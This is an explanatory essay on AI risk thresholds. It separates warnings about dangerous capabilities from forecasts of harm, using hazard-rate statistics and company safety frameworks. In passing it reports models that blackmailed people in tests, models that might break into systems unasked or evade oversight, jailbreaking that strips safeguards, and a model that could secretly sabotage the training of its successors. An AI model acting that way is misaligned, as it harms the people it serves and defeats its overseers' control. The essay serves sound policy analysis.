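# Dangerous capability and imminent harm as separate judgments in AI risk thresholds

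## The two judgments and the chain from capability to harm

Warnings about advanced artificial intelligence can contain two different judgments. The first is that an AI system has, or is close to having, a dangerous capability, such as breaking into well-defended computers or guiding a novice through making a pathogen. The second is that harm is near. These judgments rest on different evidence, and a dangerous capability can exist for years without anyone being harmed. People easily confuse the two because a capability is worrying only when it might lead to harm.

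A *capability warning* is a statement that a dangerous capability exists, or that measured ability is rising toward it, with no date for harm. A *harm forecast* is a prediction of when harm will occur, given as a date, a period or a probability per year. The difference matters most when AI developers and governments have to decide in advance what will make them act.

### From capability to damage

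A hypothetical company has trained a model that can find flaws in widely used software that the software's makers do not know about. Engineers discover this ability in testing, and for now only they can use the model. The capability already exists, but several more things have to happen before anyone is harmed.

To misuse a model's dangerous capabilities, a person needs a motive and access. A criminal group might steal the model, or the company might sell access and fail to notice what one customer is doing with it. A model could also cause harm without a criminal if it tends to misuse its own capabilities, for instance by breaking into a system that nobody asked it to touch. Developers call such tendencies propensities and assess them separately from capabilities. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company can accept the risk of deploying a model that can get around basic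 oversight if the company finds the model very unlikely to have the propensities needed for significant harm.

Then somebody has to try an attack, and a criminal with access may not bother if cheaper methods already work. The defences also have to fail, but the software's maker may have fixed the flaw by then, or a monitoring team may catch the intruder. Finally, the break-in has to do damage, which depends on whether the victim is, say, a hospital or a hobbyist's website.

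Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes such chains in safety engineering terms, as a hazard (a potential source of harm), an event and a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a biological agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin treats the capability as the hazard because it is dual-use and may or may not lead to harm. The flaw-finding model fits the same pattern. Defenders would want it as much as attackers would, because they have to find a flaw before they can fix it.

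The chain can be put into numbers. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate expected harm for each route of attack as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the harm from each success. P is a product too. An attack has stages, all of them have to work, and so the chance of success is the chance of getting through each stage, given that the earlier ones worked, multiplied together.

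Suppose, using invented figures, that attackers find an opening in 20 percent of attempts, turn half of those openings into a working attack, move through the victim's network unnoticed in 40 percent of those attacks, and do damage in half of the remaining cases. P is then 2 percent. With 1,000 attempts a year and a loss of $5 million from each success, expected harm is $100 million a year. Now suppose the company sells the public access to its model, which raises the share of attempts that find an opening to 80 percent and the number of attempts to 1,500 a year. If the other rates stay the same, P rises to 8 percent and expected harm to $600 million a year, $500 million of it due to the model.

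Anterola and colleagues multiply the model's contribution by a factor that depends on how the model is released. The factor is 1 for a model that the public can use through an online service and lower for one that only approved users can reach. It can be higher than 1 for a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, because people who download a model can copy it and strip out its safety features. With the same capability, the invented model adds $25 million of expected harm a year if the factor is 0.05 and $1 billion if it is 2.

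Defenders can also change the result. If better monitoring cuts the intruders' chance of going unnoticed from 40 percent to 10 percent, P falls back to 2 percent, even though the model finds openings as often as before.

Real values for these quantities are hard to find, and Anterola and colleagues describe their own as illustrative. They start from an estimate that cybercrime without any help from AI does $500 billion of damage worldwide each year, with a 90 percent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their evidence is weakest on how much each form of release changes exposure, which made a fortyfold difference in the example above.

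A capability warning concerns only the start of the chain, and the company's engineers can support it by testing the model. A harm forecast concerns every link and must specify a time period, because N counts attempts *per year*. Testing the model won't show how many groups want to attack a hospital or how quickly hospitals install updates. The people who know these things often work outside the company. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence on malicious actors and society's weak points.

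### Three kinds of statement

A third kind of judgment, the *capability forecast*, is a prediction of when AI systems will gain a given capability. Readers can mistake it for a harm forecast because it contains a date, or for a report that the capability already exists because it describes a dangerous capability. The table gives an invented example of each kind of judgment.

| Kind of statement | Invented example | Evidence that would support it |
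|---|---|---|
| Capability warning | "Our model can find unknown flaws in the software that runs most hospital networks." | Tests of the model, and flaws it found that outside experts could confirm |
| Capability forecast | "Models that anyone can download will be able to do the same by the end of next year." | Trends in test scores, and the time downloadable models took to catch up in the past |
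| Harm forecast | "There is a one in five chance that an attack using such a model shuts down a hospital network within twelve months." | All of the above, plus the number and aims of attackers, their access, the state of defences and the record of past attacks |

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI issued a capability warning much like the invented one, announcing in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step. The designation would be correct even if nobody ever used Astra in an attack.

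All three kinds of statement appear in one study of biological risk. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. The median expert gave a 0.3 percent chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and a 1.5 percent chance if AI came to match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Both are harm forecasts, and the second is conditional.

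Most participants also predicted that AI would not reach that score until after 2030. When the researchers tested existing models, they found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the virologists by April 2025. This result is a capability warning, and it shows that the capability forecast was wrong by five years or more. It does not show that the harm forecast was wrong, but it does meet that forecast's condition, so anyone who trusts the experts' numbers should raise their estimate from 0.3 percent to 1.5 percent. Those numbers may be unreliable, since the same group had just misjudged the speed of progress, and a good score in troubleshooting is still some way from a working pathogen. Even at 1.5 percent, the median expert thought such an epidemic very unlikely in 2028.

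The experts also estimated the annual risk in a world where AI lets half of all non-experts synthesise influenza virus. They put it at 1.25 percent, or 0.4 percent if AI companies protect their models against jailbreaking (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and the law requires sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. The AI's ability is the same in both estimates, so the threefold difference comes entirely from other links in the chain from capability to harm.

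### Frameworks and their thresholds

Developers have to decide what to do about dangerous capabilities before they know whether or when harm will come. They do this mainly through a *frontier safety framework*, a developer's published rules for testing its most capable models and responding when they become dangerous. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic became the first company to adopt such a framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

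Many of the rules in these documents are what the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls if-then commitments. For example, if testers find that a model can give novices meaningful help with making and using a biological weapon, the developer tightens security, restricts what the model will answer and monitors its use.

The "if" is usually a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. METR found such thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks. Google calls its own Critical Capability Levels. To set them, staff identify the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then determine the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to do so. Possible harm thus guides the choice of threshold, but when testers later check whether a model has reached it, they look at what the model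 can do and don't need to judge whether an attack is likely this year.

A *risk threshold* is a limit on the acceptable likelihood and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues give one possible template for AI, in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a stated amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points. Other industries have used such limits for decades. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

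Both of those limits contain a unit of time, and Koessler and colleagues argue that a risk threshold for AI needs one as well. The length of the period affects which harms count. Twelve months would suit a company's business cycle, but a group that starts on a biological weapon today may need several years, and its attack would then fall outside the period. A capability threshold avoids this problem because it doesn't specify a period.

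Koessler and colleagues agree that if harm is the concern, a limit on harm is in principle the natural trigger, but they object that nobody can yet estimate the risk from a frontier model reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, the events of most concern are rare and extreme, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to produce a low estimate. A model's capabilities are easier to evaluate, but they are an "imperfect proxy" for risk, which also depends heavily on how many malicious people use the model and how well society has prepared. The computing power used in training is even easier to measure, but it is a worse proxy. They therefore advise a company to decide how much risk is acceptable, use that limit to help choose its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when assessing a particular model.

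Others have reached much the same conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, calls capability thresholds an effective compromise in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* because they are more closely tied to risk than computing power is and simpler to measure than risk itself. For cyberattacks, *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) recommends using capability level as a stand-in for real-world risk, because a proper estimate would have to cover the cost of adopting the technology, the resources of attackers and defenders, and the size of the possible damage.

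Setting thresholds by capability alone is convenient but can put them in the wrong place. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies setting thresholds mostly asked whether a capability *could* cause large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. This can make a threshold too strict, because malicious actors may never get access to the model, or society may strengthen its defences in time. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that capability thresholds used alone can miss how people will actually use a system after release. That error could make a threshold too strict or too lenient.

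A capability stands in for risk, and a test score in turn stands in for the capability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's routine evaluations as measuring proxies. Some of these evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has.

Not every threshold is purely about capability or purely about harm. Anterola and colleagues compare two thresholds for cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" threshold applies when a model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, which depends on what the model can do. Google DeepMind's, in the September 2025 version of its framework, applied when a model gave enough help with high-impact attacks to produce "additional expected harm at severe scale". The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. The hypothetical flaw-finder,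 locked away inside its company, might be an example. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic still lists capability thresholds, but it also publishes Risk Reports, in which it explains how capabilities, threats and safeguards fit together and judges the overall level of risk.

It is therefore unclear how well the people who write frameworks, laws and public warnings (such as the two that the US government issued about encryption on 2 December 2026) keep the two judgments apart. If they always did, developers and governments might choose different triggers and prepare different responses, and people might no longer count a year without harm against a warning that never predicted any.

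## What each judgment claims and what would count against it

A year without harm counts against some warnings more than others, depending on what they claimed. To state these claims precisely, let C be the time when an AI system gains a dangerous capability, and let D be the delay between C and the harm. The harm then occurs at time C + D.

A capability warning is a claim that C has passed, or that measured ability is rising toward the threshold, and it gives little information about D. A capability forecast predicts only C, while a harm forecast predicts C + D. A harm forecast can therefore fail because the capability arrives late, or because it arrives on time and nobody uses it for years. Errors in C and D can also cancel out. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute predicted that one capability would arrive at least five years later than it did, but if D turns out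 to be longer than they assumed, their harm forecast could still be about right.

### The hazard rate

Nobody knows D in advance, but we can describe it using survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event such as a death or a machine's failure. The *hazard rate*, r, is the chance of harm per unit of time, given that no harm has happened yet.

Suppose r stays constant. Cut a year into n short slices, and the chance of getting through one slice without harm is 1 − r/n. A quiet year needs all n slices to be quiet, which has a probability of (1 − r/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−r). The chance of t quiet years is exp(−rt), and the chance of harm within t years is what remains:

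P(D ≤ t) = 1 − exp(−rt)

If harm occurs at a constant rate r of 5 percent a year, the chance of harm within ten years is about 39 percent, and the average delay is 1/r, or 20 years. The chance of three years without harm is exp(−0.15), or about 86 percent, so even someone fully convinced of the danger should expect no harm in that time.

If the rate of harm is constant, time that passes without harm makes future harm neither more nor less likely. After three years without harm, the chance of harm in the next ten is still 39 percent.

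### What quiet years show

Quiet years do carry some information, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. It compares how probable each hypothesis made the thing that happened.

One person might think it equally likely that harm has a 5 percent chance of occurring each year and that there is no danger. Three years without harm had a probability of 86 percent if the danger is real and 100 percent if it is not, so their belief in the danger falls from 50 percent to 0.86 / (0.86 + 1), or about 46 percent. Another person might think it equally likely that harm has a 90 percent chance of occurring within a year and that there is no danger. One year without harm had a probability of 10 percent if that forecast is right, so their belief in it falls from 50 percent to 0.10 / (0.10 + 1), or about 9 percent. The first person would need 45 years without harm for their belief to fall as far.

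The same arithmetic for several rates, always starting from even odds against "no danger":

| Hazard rate per year | Chance of harm in ten years | Chance of three quiet years | Belief after three quiet years | Quiet years needed to lower belief to 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3% | 99% | 49.8% | 768 |
| 1.5% | 14% | 96% | 49% | 154 |
| 5% | 39% | 86% | 46% | 46 |
| 20% | 86% | 55% | 35% | 12 |

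In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent with an AI that matches a top team of virologists. Both rates are so low that a few years without such an epidemic would be almost no evidence for one over the other. Observers would need about 190 such years to favour 0.3 percent over 1.5 percent by ten to one.

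If three years pass after a warning and nothing happens, we know only that the delay D is longer than three years, which doesn't show that the warning was false. Statisticians call such an observation censored. For example, if a patient is still alive when a study ends, researchers know that the patient lived at least that long, but they would be wrong to record that the patient will never die.

Why the years were quiet also matters. If nobody tried to misuse the capability, the record provides almost no evidence about whether an attempt would work. But suppose a hundred groups used the flaw-finding model from the earlier example, each with a claimed 8 percent chance of success, and all failed. If the claim were true, the probability of that would be about 1 in 4,000, so the failures would be strong evidence against it. If the warning prompted hospitals to strengthen their defences, a quiet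 period is even weaker evidence against the warning.

### When the rate changes

A constant rate is a simplification, and for AI it is probably a poor one. Access spreads as companies release models and other developers catch up, which pushes the rate up. Defenders repair flaws and install monitoring, which pushes it down until attackers adapt. If r varies, the formula needs the total rate accumulated over the period in place of rt:

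P(D ≤ t) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ r(s) ds)

Three dangers could each carry a 39 percent chance of harm over ten years but have different yearly rates. The first has a constant rate of 5 percent. The second starts at zero and climbs steadily to 10 percent, as might happen when a capability begins inside one company and spreads. The third starts at 10 percent and falls steadily to zero, as might happen when defenders are unprepared at first and then catch up.

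| Course of the rate over ten years | Chance that the first three years are quiet | Belief after three quiet years | Chance of harm in the remaining seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 0 to 10% | 96% | 49% | 37% |
| Constant at 5% | 86% | 46% | 30% |
| Falls from 10% to 0 | 77% | 44% | 22% |

The last column assumes that the danger is real. Quiet early years are therefore least reassuring when access is spreading, because most of the danger lies ahead. They are somewhat more reassuring when defences are improving, but even then three quiet years lower a belief that began at 50 percent by only six percentage points. Observers have to measure access and defences to learn which case applies, because they can't tell from the quiet years alone.

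People are also unsure what the rate is, so a forecaster should slowly lower the estimate as quiet years pass. If the forecaster thinks 1 percent and 9 percent a year are equally likely, three quiet years should move the average estimate from 5 percent to about 4.5 percent.

### Tests that can refute a capability warning

People with access to a model can check a capability warning much faster, because they can test it without waiting for an attacker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most careful tests so far. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to use only the internet. The others could also use the leading language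 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The people judging the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 participants with language models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict them for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median prediction was that 27 percent of the group with language models would succeed. If that had been the true success rate, the probability of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. Eight weeks of testing thus gave stronger evidence against a claim about capability than centuries without the predicted harm could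 give against a claim that its probability is 0.3 percent a year.

The test refuted the strong claim that the models of mid-2025 would let about a quarter of novices do this work in eight weeks. It provided much less evidence against the weaker claim that the models help somewhat. The researchers calculated that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, because so few people succeeded in either group. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. An effect much larger than 2.6-fold is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is quite possible. Participants with language models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

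A capability warning can also rest on the wrong measurement. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. That result still stands, as does a warning limited to the claim that models answer such questions better than virologists do. But the inference that good answers would make novices capable failed. METR adds that the trial covered only one threat, novices doing lab work, and left open whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons. The trial may also have understated what the models could do, because participants were still learning to use them. Forty percent of those with language models never uploaded an image for the model to examine.

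A negative result also doesn't stay valid for long. AI companies released four new frontier models while the trial was running. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) presents a reanalysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection before assembling them. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had asked for the correct ones but only 12 succeeded, which suggested that the others failed because they lacked practical skill. But the notebooks showed that many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used both the right pieces and the right method, so as many as 41 percent of those who could have succeeded did.

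Part of the failure therefore came from bad advice, which better models can correct. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. The trial remains good evidence that C had not passed for mid-2025 models, at least for this capability in the hands of novices, but it is weak evidence about late-2026 models.

Parry and colleagues also measured how much such a result changed forecasts of harm. Respondents estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, both before and after learning the trial's outcome. Among the 65 who answered both times, the median fell from 0.3 percent to 0.2 percent. Nearly half did not change their estimate, and nine raised it. When the respondents imagined a future trial in which language models made novices five times as likely to succeed, their median rose only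 to 0.7 percent. This pattern is reasonable if novices make only some of the attempts, or if other obstacles remain.

The warner usually assumes a path from the capability to harm, and someone can refute the warning without testing the model by proving that a step on that path cannot work. One impossible step is enough, because an attack has to get through all of them. Suppose the flaw-finding model discovers a serious error in hospital software, and engineers then prove that no outside input can reach the faulty code. The model can still find errors, but the warning about this one was wrong. The proof has to cover every route the warner had in mind. If the engineers show only that the attack is difficult, they have lowered the rate but not refuted the warning.

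### Whether danger without a rate means anything

One objection is that the distinction is pointless, because risk always refers to some period and nobody has reason to call a capability dangerous if it adds no risk in any period. On this view, a capability warning either is a harm forecast without a number or has no content.

A glass is fragile even if it sits in a cupboard for a century and never breaks. Philosophers call fragility a disposition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) starts from the observation that an object can have a disposition whatever it actually does. According to the simplest analysis, a glass is fragile if it *would* break *if* struck. This claim is substantive even though it gives no date or rate, and anyone can check it by striking a similar glass.

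The simple analysis has trouble with a glass wrapped in packing material. A blow would not break the glass, yet most people would still call it fragile. The philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman offer an account that fits AI better. They propose that an object is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of the detailed situations where it is struck. Because proportions come in degrees, one glass can be more fragile than another.

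A model is dangerous if people who tried to misuse it would succeed in a large enough proportion of realistic attempts. That proportion is P in the formula for expected harm. The capability warning leaves out only N, the number of attempts per year, so it makes a claim that a tester can investigate without knowing how many attackers there are.

Safeguards can prevent a model from causing harm, as packing can prevent a glass from breaking. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers to find out what the models could do for a novice. Some philosophers argue that a packed glass is disposed to break only when struck without its packing. For AI, the disagreement is over whether a well-guarded model is itself dangerous or would be dangerous only without its safeguards. Both sides expect the same result if a thief steals the model and removes the safeguards, so a warning should state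 whether it refers to the model with or without them.

Some dispositions, such as a model's propensities, are closer to rates. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) uses instructions to push a model along a scale from −3 to +3 and scores how it responds. When an AI system could cause harm on its own initiative, its propensities help determine how often it tries, so they affect N as well as P. A warning about propensity therefore gives more information about timing than a warning about capability, but it still doesn't include how many opportunities the system will have.

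The objection is right about decisions, however. A fragile glass in a locked vault needs no packing, and a warning that gives no idea at all of the rate can't tell anyone whether a safeguard is worth its price. A decision-maker needs some timing, and a short calculation shows how much. Let L be the loss if harm occurs, s the share of the risk that a safeguard removes, and k its cost per year. For small rates, the safeguard is worth buying if

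r × L × s > k, or r > k / (L × s)

Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and removes a tenth of the risk of an outbreak that would do $1 trillion in damage. It pays for itself if the annual chance of such an outbreak is above 0.05 percent. The decision-maker doesn't need to know whether the outbreak would come in 2028 or 2040, or whether the true annual chance is 0.3 percent or 1 percent, since the decision is the same in each case.

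A usable warning therefore needs a rough lower bound on the rate over the planning period, but it does not need a date. The period matters because rates change. If a safeguard takes three years to build, the relevant rate is the one from the fourth year on, when a capability that spreads slowly may pose most of its danger.

Even a rough lower bound can be hard to agree on. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance of an outbreak in 2028 was 0.3 percent, but a quarter of the respondents put it at 0.005 percent or less. At 0.005 percent, the safeguard in the example would cost ten times what it is worth, while at the median estimate it would be worth more than it costs. A warner who wants the safeguard built has to argue that the annual chance is above 0.05 percent, where it breaks even.

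### Whether an undated warning can be falsified

Critics complain that nothing could prove an undated warning wrong. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a version of this complaint about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that AI much more capable than humans would kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues have a stake in the dispute, because they write for Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, but their argument still deserves an answer.

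They want a theory that makes predictions about systems people can already examine, and they argue that one which makes predictions only about future superintelligence is "functionally unfalsifiable". They do not ask for a date, and they accept that it would be unreasonable to demand an existing hostile superintelligence as proof. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not predict how easily developers would get language models to behave in a friendly way, and later maintained that their theory had been compatible with this all along.

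Yudkowsky and Soares point to evidence from existing systems, including models that blackmailed people in tests and a chatbot that began making antisemitic statements. Barnett and colleagues reply that these behaviours are recognisably human and so count against the theory that AI systems have alien motives. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that friendly conversation is weak evidence about a model's motives, because developers train models to produce it.

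If a model would be equally friendly in conversation with or without hostile aims, then by Bayes' rule its friendliness is not evidence either way. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore discount it, but they then need some other observation that would be more likely if their theory were true than if it were false. Barnett and colleagues compare suspecting hidden motives to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office has poisoned them. The comparison is persuasive largely because people have long experience with colleagues, but they have no comparable experience with AI systems more capable than themselves. It still shows why the mere possibility of hidden motives is poor evidence of danger, though it doesn't show that the systems are safe.

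A warning about a present capability is much easier to check. "This model can find unknown flaws in hospital software" gives no date for harm, yet a well-run test could refute it this week. A date doesn't necessarily make a claim easier to check. Nobody can show that a forecast of catastrophe by 2100 has failed until 2100. A claimed rate of 0.3 percent a year could be refuted in principle, but as the table of quiet years shows, no one alive would see enough years to do it. In practice, people have to check the parts of such a rate separately, for example by testing the model, counting attempts and measuring how often defences hold.

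The objection succeeds when the person giving the warning won't name any result that would count against it. This can happen gradually. A model fails a test, and the person replies that the testers lacked skill, which may well be true, as it partly was in the laboratory trial. Skilled testers then fail too, and the person says the model hid its ability. When a later model also fails, the person says the capability is still on its way. Each reply may be reasonable, but someone who always has another one has stopped making a claim about the model. They can avoid this by saying before the test what result would lead them to withdraw the warning, and which models and users that result would cover.

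## What company frameworks and laws say about capability and time

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have written three of the best-known frontier safety frameworks. Some of their clauses describe what a model can do now, others describe what a later model will do, and a few concern the likelihood of harm. Most clauses that call for stronger safeguards describe a present ability, and no threshold in the three frameworks includes a date for harm.

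Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework took effect on 8 July 2026, and Google published version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April 2026. The latest full text of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) still appears to be the April 2025 version. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework after Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

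### Thresholds for what a model can do now

OpenAI defines two capability levels in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A "High" capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a "Critical" one could introduce unprecedented new pathways. The framework defines these levels more concretely for each field. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, and Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

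Anthropic words its two weapons thresholds in much the same way. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one, which concerns new weapons at least as destructive as COVID-19, if a team with millions of dollars could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred.

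All three companies measure how much a model helps against a fixed point in the past. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic's higher threshold with the best AI models of 2023, and Google with a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline keeps the threshold from rising as other dangerous tools spread. But a model can also cross the threshold while adding little danger, because attackers can already get the same help elsewhere.

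Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI (systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend) depends on use as well as ability. It applies when people rely heavily on AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and can, to some degree, act alone and in secret. The company could therefore cross this threshold by giving an existing model more access. The concern is sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe", for instance by a model that secretly changes how the company trains its successors. Such sabotage could succeed years before anybody is hurt.

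OpenAI and Google also use phrases that describe how fast harm would unfold once it began, though these can be mistaken for claims about how soon it will begin. OpenAI tracks only capabilities whose risks are, among other things, "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people would feel the harm at once or could not undo it. Google cites the "lower velocity" of harm from AI that manipulates people's beliefs as one reason not to demand very costly security for such models.

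### Clauses that look ahead

Companies test their models at intervals, so a model could cross a capability threshold between two rounds of tests. Google, which calls these thresholds Critical Capability Levels, guards against this with *alert thresholds*, which are set at lower levels of measured ability to give early warning. The gap between the two is the *safety buffer*. For example, Google needs a warning now if a model might reach a Critical Capability Level in four months and the next tests are six months away.

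A crossed alert threshold is therefore a forecast about capability. In Google's glossary, it indicates that a critical level "may be reached in the foreseeable future" because of the speed of progress. It does not show who might misuse the model or when.

After an alert, Google's staff assess how close the model is to the critical level, analyse the risk with internal and outside experts, and draw up a response plan. The plan usually consists mainly of safeguards. But if they find the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level, they may change the alert threshold instead. This is sensible if the original test was too easy, but it also allows a company to respond to an alert by changing the threshold rather than adding safeguards. Google has set no numerical limit on such changes.

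Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", a measure that combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the figure with informal estimates because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be. Anthropic (2026) also says on its policy page that one set of its evaluations had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

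The current Anthropic policy applies the words "imminently" and "soon" to capabilities. The company promises to delay development as needed if it has built or "will imminently develop" a highly capable model, meaning one past the threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic could argue strongly that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. Both conditions for a delay can rest on forecasts of what AI developers will build, without any forecast of an attack.

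The most explicit duty to forecast capabilities is in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies can choose to sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must define tiers for each major risk in terms of capabilities, and can add other measures such as risk estimates. They must then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must justify it and state their assumptions. A company that answers "between March and December 2027" has predicted when the capability will arrive (C), but not the delay before any harm (D).

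### Thresholds worded as rates of progress

All three companies worry that AI could speed up the research that produces better AI, and some of their thresholds for this risk refer to the rate of progress. A model reaches the first of Google's two levels when the company has used it to accelerate AI development and AI progress has sped up substantially "from historical rates". The second level is a present capability, the ability to do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost.

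Anthropic also sets two conditions, either of which meets its threshold. The first is that a set of models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that the rate of progress in AI capabilities doubles, research automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

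Anthropic defines a doubled rate as two years of baseline progress in one year. Because gains in effective compute multiply from year to year, doubling the rate squares the annual gain. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a baseline year, so effective compute grows 9-fold. At double the rate, it grows 81-fold (9²) in one year.

Doubling the rate of progress is a much stronger condition than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the research effort may produce less than twice the progress. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy mentioned compressing two years of progress into one, and readers pointed out that the wording could mean either. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress. OpenAI's High level for self-improvement is closer to a measure of productivity. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of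 the 2025 text, the model's effect has to equal that of giving every OpenAI researcher a capable assistant.

OpenAI's Critical level requires much greater acceleration. One way for a model to reach it is to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. With g = 9, five times the baseline rate would mean a gain of 9⁵, or 59,049, in a single year. This is only a rough comparison, because OpenAI measures progress differently.

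Anthropic also requires progress to be twice as fast as it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Suppose the fastest past rate was 10 units a year. A chip shortage would now limit the field to 4 units without AI, but with AI it manages 9. AI has more than doubled the rate, yet the threshold is not met, because 9 is less than 20, twice the fastest past rate. Anthropic settled this case in July 2026, reasoning that if other factors keep cancelling out AI's contribution, progress may continue at the same pace rather than accelerate. It added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

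Anthropic counts the threshold as met if it can "observe *or expect*" the doubled rate. The company can therefore cross it by revising a forecast, without building a new model, as it did in November 2026. There is a good reason to include expectations: as Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the research behind faster progress is already over by the time a trend in test scores reveals it. But outsiders cannot check an expectation as easily as a measurement, particularly when the company keeps some of its forecasts private.

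Even an observed doubling doesn't supply a date for harm. If a dangerous capability is X years away at the baseline rate, and progress runs at v times that rate, harm comes after

X/v + D

years. Let X be four years and D three. At the baseline rate, harm comes in year seven. If progress doubles, the capability arrives after two years instead of four, and harm comes in year five. Doubling the speed has removed two years from the wait and has not cut it in half. Faster progress might also shorten D, because other developers would catch up sooner, or lengthen it, because defenders would have better tools. Someone who knows only that v = 2 knows neither X nor D and cannot calculate a date at all.

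METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July 2026 was low, but considered it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold for automated research.

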